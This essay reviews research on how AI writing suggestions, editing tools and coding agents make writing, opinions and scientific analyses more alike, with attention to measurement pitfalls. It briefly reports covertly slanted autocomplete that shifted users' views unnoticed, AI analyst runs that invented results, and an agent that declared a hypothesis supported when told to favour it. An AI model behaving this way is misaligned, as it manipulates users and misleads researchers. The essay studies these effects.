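One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and setting off firecrackers. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but much of the rest could describe almost any holiday, such as family gatherings, new clothes, gifts, and a time of "happiness and warmth".

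The food texts show a similar difference. One participant writing without suggestions described chicken biryani in the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while another who had suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". A participant writing about Onam, a harvest festival in Kerala, without suggestions explained that the festive meal includes meat in the north of the state and is mostly vegetarian elsewhere. A text written with suggestions included the meal's name but no description of the food, and the rest was about flowers, traditional clothes, family gatherings, games and cultural events.

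Different people wrote the two texts in each pair, so the pairs can't show what any one writer would have included without suggestions. Some texts written with suggestions still had plenty of detail. One about Ugadi, a new year festival, described offering a special dish to the household's deities before the family eats it.

Suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, but 13.9% of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions, compared with 12.5% without them. Sushi, a frequent first suggestion for food, appeared in three Indian texts with suggestions and none without. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% with them. However, their list of choices shows that 23 of the 36 Indians with suggestions did so, or 64%. The 44% seems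 to come from counting the 16 different Indian names instead of the people who chose them.

Most writers resisted the first suggestion and then let the model fill in the description. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that people who write with inline suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and extending what the AI presents. A person who would have remembered the date chutney may instead consider the suggested phrase "rich flavors," which is usually acceptable.

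### Why similar speed can hide unequal service

A model that always completes "My favorite festival is" with "Christmas" saves time for anyone who was going to write that. Without suggestions, one in eight Indians chose Christmas. If half of Americans would choose it, the suggestion is right four times as often for them as for Indians.

Widening the distribution wouldn't fix this, because Indian writers need a model that narrows toward a different answer. Suppose 40% of Indian writers want Diwali and 12.5% want Christmas, and the model suggests Christmas half of the time and Diwali a tenth of the time. These two suggestions would be right for Indian writers about 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.4), slightly less than the 12.5% from always suggesting Christmas. If the model had the writer's location and always suggested Diwali to writers in India, it would be right for them 40% of the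 time.

Once a writer has typed "Diwali", the model adapts, but its most likely description may still be one meant for outsiders, because much of the English text about Diwali probably explains the festival to people who don't celebrate it. An American who accepts a stock description of Thanksgiving also loses personal detail, but that description comes from people who celebrate the holiday.

The time measurements don't capture this difference because they are based only on words and seconds. An Indian writer who accepts a generic sentence saves as much time as an American who accepts an accurate one.

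### Slanted suggestions and narrow ones

Naaman and other colleagues have also studied autocomplete that favors one side of an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

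People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Haste explains only part of this, since the difference was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, and participants took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant.

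In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favorable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and more than half found the suggestions balanced and reasonable even when the assistant contradicted their own view.

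*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those given slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. These people probably disagreed with the AI's position more than average from the start, so the comparison may understate the effect on them.

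The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics (the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking). Researchers measured everyone's opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved toward the AI's position, and warning people about the bias made no difference. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the shifts last. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

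The models in these experiments were slanted, meaning they favored one side. Slant is different from narrowness, which is a model's tendency to repeat itself.

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | The same even-handed paragraph every time | Many arguments, evenly split between the sides |
| Slanted | The same argument against social media every time | Many different arguments against social media |

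Jakesch and colleagues' critical assistant belongs in the bottom right cell. They set the temperature to 0.85 and penalized repetition to keep its suggestions varied, but the assistant still changed people's minds. Tests of variety alone would miss this kind of influence, and a higher temperature wouldn't remove it. In the India study, GPT-4o's first suggestions were narrow because they always named the same festival, and slanted because that festival came from one culture. Narrowness and slant often occur together because post-training can turn a slight preference for one answer into near certainty, as with the city car ban.

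A model can also make people more alike without favoring a side. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), extensive use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. This still harms the writers, because their own positions disappear. The direction of the effect depends on the tool and the task. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI assistance made people seem more opinionated to readers.

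### Drafts and prompts that fit the writer's culture

The India study used one model and one language, so its results could be specific to Indian English. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote in their native languages. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor, such as a refusal or a request for a favor. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and deferential for the other.

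The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Unaided Japanese emails contained more of them than unaided American emails. The table shows how the rate changed when people used a draft.

| Draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Deferential | +0.23 | +4.90 |

A draft in the other culture's style changed people's emails 9 to 16 times as much as one in their own. This is mostly because people kept most of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from it, so a draft further from the writer's usual style changed the email more. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but the more important finding is how little people edited. The results exclude people who didn't request both drafts, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the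 Japanese.

The small changes in the matching cells support localization, which means adapting a model to its users' culture. Some localization already happens. The models that Sakai and colleagues used to write candidate drafts produced 10.5 markers per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English.

But localization protects only a group's average style, not the differences between its members. The paper's regression predicts that if one person's unaided email had 5 more markers per 100 words than a colleague's, the gap would shrink to about 0.35 when both started from the same draft. Part of that drop would occur without AI, because a single email is a noisy measure of someone's style. Still, if every employee in Japan starts from the same suitably deferential draft, their emails will fit the typical Japanese style but be nearly identical to each other.

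Prompts can also reduce the loss slightly. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite texts containing expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When told to make a text more professional, the models removed 53% of these expressions, including 72% of those that convey politeness or social position. For example, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

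Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice" and regional expressions lowered the average rate of removal by 29%. But asking only for better clarity and grammar lowered it by 19%, so much of the improvement came from dropping the word "professional". The models sometimes kept a word such as "kindly" but lost the respect for rank that it conveys. Navneet and colleagues did not have speakers of these varieties judge the results.

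Telling people about a model's values may make them more selective about its suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that people rely less on the AI when they are told about its values. People who accept fewer suggestions can still be influenced by reading them, so this finding is consistent with the failure of warnings in the opinion experiments.

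### Writing for foreign readers

Some writers want their text to resemble everyone else's. Sakai and colleagues' Japanese participants were writing in Japanese to a supervisor they had known for years, so a blunt email could damage the relationship. One of those participants might be grateful for the direct draft when writing in English to a client in Chicago. Likewise, a reader in Denver may not understand "do the needful" as readily as a colleague in Delhi would.

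The benefit may be greatest for researchers who have to publish in a second language. *Research Borderlands* (2025) warns that uniform writing could harm science in the long run, but accepts that help with adapting a text may let people who aren't fluent in English overcome structural barriers. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened traces of the author's native language. An author who suspects that reviewers mark down foreign-sounding English may want those traces weakened. Writers have another reason to use AI, since *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more.

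These writers want standard English, but the tools also change what they say. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. People writing in a second language may find such changes harder to notice. A foreign reader of the biryani text might need its grammar corrected, but would learn more from the mentions of nutmeg and date chutney than from the phrase "rich flavors".

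Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients could gradually adjust their own norms to the emails they receive, so if many people accept the same style, readers may also come to expect it. Writers who use AI to avoid being judged for their English would then make it harder for others to write without AI.

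## Public writing since ChatGPT: measuring a loss of variety

If readers come to expect one polished style, public writing should grow more uniform as more people use AI. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether this is happening, so researchers have compared large collections of texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven sources and concluded that writing styles are becoming more alike. But in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), Liu and Shu showed that, with a common measure of such changes, a change in text length can look like a change in content.

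### What changed after ChatGPT's release

Sourati and colleagues followed three sources over time: stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, local news from Patch (a network of community news sites), and abstracts of computer science preprints. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the share of its words that are distinct and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across the texts and averaged the five variances.

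The variance of complexity scores shows whether texts are similarly complex, but not whether they express the same ideas. If half of the writers score 0.4 and half score 0.6, the variance is 0.01. If everyone scores 0.5, the variance is zero, even if no two people write about the same subject.

| Source | Texts | Variance at ChatGPT's release | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No clear change | Began to fall |
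| Patch articles | 379,583 | Sharp drop | Began to fall (barely significant) |
| Preprint abstracts | 80,238 | No clear change | Fell nearly three times as fast as before |

SCIMEX's press summary *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an immediate drop in variety when ChatGPT came out, but only the Patch articles show one. Few local reporters could have adopted ChatGPT within weeks, so something else may have caused that drop. The gradual declines are better evidence of ChatGPT's effect, though variance in the preprint abstracts was already falling before its release.

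The researchers also used a program that detects AI-written text to estimate the share of such texts each month, and tested whether that share helped predict the variance in later months. It did for Reddit and the preprints but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model includes data from the previous 20 months, which requires estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

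### What happens when a model edits a text

A second experiment tested the effect of AI directly. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that the variance in complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50% depending on the texts and the model. However, it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, and it did not change when GPT-3.5 rephrased a set of student essays.

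The rewritten texts kept most of their content. The embedding similarity between a text and its rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers rated 20 pairs for similarity of meaning, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. Such scores can miss small but important changes, since removing "not" can reverse a claim without lowering the similarity much. This may be why Abdulhai and colleagues did find changes in meaning.

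The style changed more visibly. In one story, a prisoner strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side. After a request for academic style, this became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

Style also contains clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from four more collections: speeches in the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news articles, and Facebook posts. They then applied them to AI-edited versions. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight. The last column is calculated from the others.

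| Trait | Original texts | Edited texts | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Editing removed at least a third of the classifiers' advantage over guessing on every trait. The drops look small because the classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with.

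This probably overstates the loss of information, because the classifiers were trained only on unedited texts. Editing made authors look older, less empathetic, more often male and more often Democratic. If editing makes every speech sound a little more Democratic, the old classifier will mislabel many Republicans, but a new one trained on edited speeches might still tell the parties apart.

A third analysis avoids this problem by checking whether known links between words and traits survive editing. Some links weakened a lot. The difference in how often men and women use negative emotion words fell from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. Others survived, such as the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words. But some links that the paper marks as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically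 insignificant.

Losing these clues isn't always bad for the writer. Sourati and colleagues worry that signs of depression may become harder to detect, but they acknowledge that companies and governments can use the same clues for discrimination and surveillance.

### How text length can look like convergence

Liu and Shu's criticism began with Liu's own earlier study of two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, conservatives' comments became more similar to each other, by 0.0081 on the cosine scale, than the earlier trend predicted, while liberals' comments changed much less.

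The study used DeBERTa, a language model that had not been trained to compare texts, and represented each comment by the average of its tokens' vectors. Averages over many words differ less from each other than averages over a few, so longer comments score as more similar whatever their content. To measure this, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This 0.064 rise is eight times the effect in Liu's earlier study, although the writers and topics were the same at every length.

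Liu and Shu then built a placebo, a version of the data in which only the lengths are real:

1. Take the sampled comments for one forum, political group and month.
2. Replace each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all forums, groups and months.
3. Do the same for every other month and group. Each month keeps its mix of lengths, but its topics, authors and politics are now random.
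4. Calculate the similarity for each month again and repeat the original statistical analysis.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 50 times and average the results.

ChatGPT could have affected the placebo only through the length of comments. But conservatives' comments in the placebo became more similar relative to liberals' by 0.0072, which is 81% of the 0.0089 that Liu and Shu found in the real sample.

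The apparent rise in similarity came from a change in comment length that ended before ChatGPT's release. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that long. Their measured similarity fell as they got shorter and leveled off when their length did. The statistical model extrapolated the earlier fall, so the leveling off looked like a rise.

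Measured similarity can also rise simply because texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers became longer after ChatGPT's release, and their measured similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations. The placebo rose by 1.9 on one site and 2.1 on the other, so the change in length is enough to account for the entire increase.

The simplest remedy is to compare only texts of similar length. When Liu and Shu did this for the Reddit comments, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer significant with any of three embedding models. Switching to an embedding model trained to compare sentences isn't enough. Liu and Shu tried two, and cutting comments short barely affected one but affected the other more than DeBERTa.

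With length controlled, conservatives' and liberals' comments on the forums became much more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this convergence stopped before ChatGPT arrived. Liu and Shu chose the corrected measure after discovering the problem with the original one, and they offer the result only as a description of two forums.

### A correction that reverses a real effect

Researchers often try to correct embeddings by subtracting the average vector of all the texts, to remove what they have in common, and then rescaling each remaining vector to length 1. Liu and Shu tested this correction on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which writers with access to AI ideas produced more similar stories. The effect appeared with all three embedding models before the correction but reversed in all three after it, so that the AI-assisted stories looked more varied than the others.

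The rescaling causes this. Suppose that, after the subtraction, two AI-assisted stories are at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two unaided stories are at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

| | Distance before rescaling | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted stories | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Unaided stories | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The two AI-assisted stories start out five times closer together. But both are close to the average, so subtracting it leaves little of either story, and rescaling then magnifies the small difference between them. Liu and Shu recommend measuring each text's distance from the center of its group without rescaling, which recovers the original effect.

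### Which results the criticism affects

The main result of Sourati and colleagues doesn't depend on embeddings, so the criticism doesn't apply to it directly. They used embedding similarity only to check that rewriting preserved meaning and as one input to their classifiers. The criticism affects the meaning check more, since a similarity of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores the same program gives unrelated texts.

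Length could still affect the main result in another way, because some of the complexity measures depend on it. For example, the ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.60 in a 200-word story with 120 distinct words, but it will usually be lower in a 1,000-word story by the same writer, because common words recur. If stories became more similar in length, the variance of this ratio would fall even if nobody's vocabulary changed. A placebo matched on length could test for this too.

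Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measure variety with embeddings. Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI are mostly safe if they use a suitable embedding model. Comparisons over time are riskier, and Liu and Shu couldn't confirm that any of the 12 such studies adjusted its similarity scores for length. One of these covers online petitions, which became much longer when their writers got access to AI.

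### Petitions that read better and did no better

In October 2023, the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate the tool's effect. If petitions in all four countries had been following similar trends, any new difference between Australia and the other countries during those weeks probably came from the tool.

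| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | – | −2.5 percentage points (not significant) |

Similarity between the petitions rose by 23%, but their length rose by 49%, which may explain some of the apparent convergence. The wording of their titles also changed, with plain verbs such as "stop" becoming less dominant and "implement" and "establish" becoming more common.

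Independent raters found petitions from after the tool's launch better written and more persuasive than earlier ones, by almost a standard deviation on both measures. But the later petitions were no more likely to get a comment or ten signatures. The number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, and people who had written petitions before did no better with the tool, so an influx of less capable writers doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

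Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts contain less of the local knowledge that persuades people, that readers may suspect AI wrote them, and that petition writers who put in less work may also do less to promote their petitions. They didn't test these explanations. Better-written petitions were more likely to succeed before the tool arrived, but this link then weakened or even reversed. Good writing may once have been a sign of a committed organizer, but it can't be one if anyone can produce it in minutes. In that case, each petition writer has a reason to use the tool even though petition writers as a group gain nothing from it.

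### Similar wording with different approaches

Even when texts become more similar in wording, their ideas may stay as varied as before. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separated wording from ideas in computer code, using 61,565 programs from contests on Kaggle, where people compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

His simplest example is the seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used this number, and by May 2026 it was 92%. The share grew by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 afterwards. Almost any other number would have worked equally well, so this convergence does little harm.

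Burtch compared whole programs in two ways. He measured similarity of wording by counting words and word pairs, and similarity of approach with an embedding model for code. He tested both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. The word counts grouped programs by naming style, and the embedding model grouped them by method.

In the real contests, wording became more similar after ChatGPT, but Burtch found no significant change in approach. The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine learning algorithms didn't converge. Burtch attributes this to programmers telling the AI which algorithm they want and leaving the routine details to it.

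The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. From Burtch's average-distance measure, we can't rule out that approaches converged as quickly as wording did. The measure also subtracts the average and rescales, the correction that reversed Doshi and Hauser's effect. His second measure, the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs vary, involves no rescaling, and it fell clearly for wording but not for approach. However, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written comments in the code. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed, and programmers at work may have less reason to try unusual methods.

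Evidence from academic writing is also mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It found that the papers became harder to read and their vocabulary became more varied, which it presents as evidence against homogenization. But the vocabulary within each paper can become more varied while the papers become more alike, as happened with the texts of Indian writers who used AI suggestions.

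The amount of phrasing shared between papers is a better test. It began to rise in 2021, before any author could have used ChatGPT, and by 2026 it had returned to its historical level. This pattern fits poorly with a steady loss of variety caused by AI, at least in this field. It doesn't contradict Sourati and colleagues, who measured something else and also found that average complexity rose while variation between texts shrank.

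### Whether convergence weakens collective reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that similar style comes with similar thinking, which would matter much more than similar style alone. They cite research in which groups of problem solvers with different methods outperformed groups of the best individual solvers. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few language models, which supply arguments as well as information. Books and search engines also spread the same information to many people, but readers still had to work out their own arguments. What people write with the models then becomes training data for later models, which could make the narrowing worse.

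Shared thinking can make the average of many people's estimates much less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate a quantity, and each is typically off by 10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the average is typically off by only 0.3. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by 3.2. If AI then halves each person's error to 5 and the correlation stays the same, the average is off by 1.6, which is five times worse than it was when people were individually less accurate but their errors were independent.

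This argument holds only if people's errors become more alike, but most of the evidence from public writing is about style. Two people who reach different estimates and then ask the same model to polish their explanations still make independent errors, but if they ask the model for the estimate, they will probably share its mistakes. Burtch's explanation for the Kaggle results, that people converge on whatever they leave to the AI, suggests the same distinction.

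Burtch also found a possible sign of shared mistakes. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on part of the test data and decides the contest on a hidden part. In contests where programs were more similar, scores fell more on the hidden part, which could happen if many contestants had fitted their programs to the same quirks in the visible data. This is a correlation, and the type of contest could explain both the similarity and the larger drop in scores.

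Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that variety has drawbacks, because people who share conventions coordinate and understand each other more easily. A standard style can also protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice.

*Bland new world*, a September 2026 feature in *Nature*, gives two reasons uniformity may not last: cultures keep producing new variety, and people avoid phrasing that sounds like AI. The CHI papers provide some support for both. Their shared phrasing has fallen back to its old level, and words typical of AI became much more common around 2024 and then declined.

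But people also pick up a model's habits without noticing. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led them to adopt some of its words, and the effect lasted through an unrelated task.

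Avoidance also works only for habits that people recognize. Kosch and colleagues cite Geng and Trotta's finding that several words typical of AI became much rarer in early 2024, once people knew to associate them with it. "Significant", which is much harder to recognize as a sign of AI, kept becoming more common.

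## Scientific research: the choice of analyses and of topics

Readers of a scientific paper can spot a word such as "delve", but they can't see the analyses its authors could have run but didn't. Many-analyst studies make these choices visible by giving the same data and question to many independent teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

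Teams can disagree without making mistakes. One might adjust for each player's position and another for the league. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different estimates. In a finance study with 164 teams, the spread between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis, which is the only uncertainty a published confidence interval includes.

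Suppose ten analysts' estimates of an effect are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, each with a margin of error of 0.1. The interval is 0 to 0.2 for the lowest estimate and 0.4 to 0.6 for the highest, so two readers who each see one analysis could see incompatible results. A reader who sees all ten learns that the result depends on the analysts' choices.

Now suppose ten AI agents all report 0.3. If the analysts differed because of programming errors or arbitrary details, the agents have removed useless noise. But if the analysts differed because of defensible choices, the result still depends on those choices, and readers can no longer see that it does. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) argues that this would replace a visible disagreement with a hidden dependence on whatever option the models happen to share. The loss is like that of a chatbot user who can no longer detect uncertainty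 by repeating a question, except that here there may be no single right answer to look up.

### Coding agents compared with human teams

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested whether agents narrow the range of analyses in this way. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, two agents that write and run their own programs. The agents had to determine whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent started from scratch 20 times with the same prompt and survey data. The table compares these runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams, each of which could also try several analyses.

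| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Immigration significantly reduces support | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Immigration significantly increases support | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| No significant effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Typical overlap between two analyses' choices | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

The overlap between two analyses is the number of choices they share, divided by the number that at least one of them made. It covers 174 possible choices, such as including a particular country.

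Whether the agents were narrower than the human teams depends on the measure. Claude Code ran three times as many analyses as the human teams, and its choices varied about as much as theirs. But its estimates had a narrower spread on three of the seven outcomes, and it rarely found that immigration increases support. Codex's estimates were spread almost as widely as the human teams', but its choices were much more alike than theirs. For example, 95% of its runs used ordinary linear regression and none used logistic regression, an alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches human diversity, but it does so only in the number of analyses, which overlap more than the human teams' do.

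Both agents varied less than the human teams in which countries they included, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement between those teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. If immigration had a different effect there, the chance that at least one analysis could find it would be 94% with ten human teams and 40% with ten Codex runs.

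Claude Code's main analysis also usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, while all 342 analyses by the sampled human teams focused on one or the other. This choice adds variety if only a few researchers use Claude Code, but if most of them do, their results will all depend on it.

The final verdicts were similar, with 8 of 72 human teams, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs and 3 of Codex's finding support for the hypothesis. The agents could search the web, where the earlier results are public, so some of their verdicts may not be independent. The study also covers only one question and two agents.

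Repeated runs also share any bias in their prompt. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Merely telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had little effect on either agent's estimates. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by contrast, found that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

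Some of the variation between AI analysts is worth removing. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models, and a third of the analyses failed an automated audit, for reasons that included invented results. But those that passed still disagreed, in one dataset even about whether the effect was positive or negative.

### When every agent picks the same measure

Gao and Xiao's experiment includes a real case like that of the ten agents that all report 0.3. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024. When testing whether trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true because the share price also changed.

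Gao and Xiao then gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, down from 10.7. The only Codex agent that used dollars found a rise of 5.8%. A researcher who ran ten Codex agents would probably see close agreement and not learn that the answer depends on the unit.

Different versions of Claude also had fixed preferences; for example, 87% of the agents using Sonnet 4.6 chose one standard measure of market efficiency, and all 50 using Opus 4.6 chose another. Mixing models therefore revealed a choice that repeated runs of Opus would have hidden. But it did not reveal the option of calculating relative changes, which 58% of the teams chose in the human study on which Gao and Xiao based their experiment. All 150 agents instead fitted a trend line with ordinary regression. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their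 instructions may have favored trend lines.

Agents can also converge after they see each other's work. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged, but showing each agent the five top-rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same type of measure. The agents were mostly imitating the reports, so such agreement is weak evidence of which analysis is better. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

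Researchers can find out how much a result depends on analytic choices without relying on random variation between agents. Gao and Xiao developed a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another rejects those that aren't defensible, and a third runs many combinations of the rest. In one of the ten papers they checked, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome and 2% of those that used an alternative. The median cost was $56 per paper. Consistent agents are useful for this method because they can run every combination in the same way. But the system can't test a choice that no agent lists, and the missing relative-change analyses show that agents can omit a common one.

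### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

AI may also make scientists' choices of what to study more alike. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), using 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI.

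Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Part of this gap may come from how Hao and colleagues identified AI users. If one AI paper is enough to count someone as a user, prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If AI papers were spread at random, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of having written one, and a scientist with 30 would have a 20% chance. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

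They measured the range of topics in each field as follows:

1. Convert every paper into a vector of 768 numbers, using an embedding model trained on scientific papers.
2. Draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random.
3. Average the vectors in each group to find its center.
4. Record the distance from the center to the farthest paper in the group.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the typical distances.

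The distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. This measurement compares two kinds of papers and doesn't show a decline over time, although the paper's summary describes it as AI shrinking the range of topics studied. Adding AI papers to a field doesn't remove any topics from it, so the overall range would shrink only if scientists gave up other work to write AI papers.

The range depends only on the farthest paper, so 999 papers on one protein and one on something unrelated could have a very wide range. Hao and colleagues also calculated an entropy, which was lower for AI papers in every field, so their result doesn't depend only on outliers. A harder problem is that AI papers share methods as well as topics. A study of lung tumors and a study of bone fractures may have more similar embeddings if both describe neural networks that classify images.

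The study's other main result is a 22% drop in engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If ten papers cite a study, at most 45 citations are possible among them. If nine of these exist for a typical non-AI study, a 22% drop would leave seven for an AI study. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's work. But the papers that cited an AI study covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI study, so individual AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower research.

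These findings don't isolate a narrow output distribution as the cause. The study covers AI tools of all kinds, mostly from before ChatGPT. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories and don't write or suggest anything. The study is also observational, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

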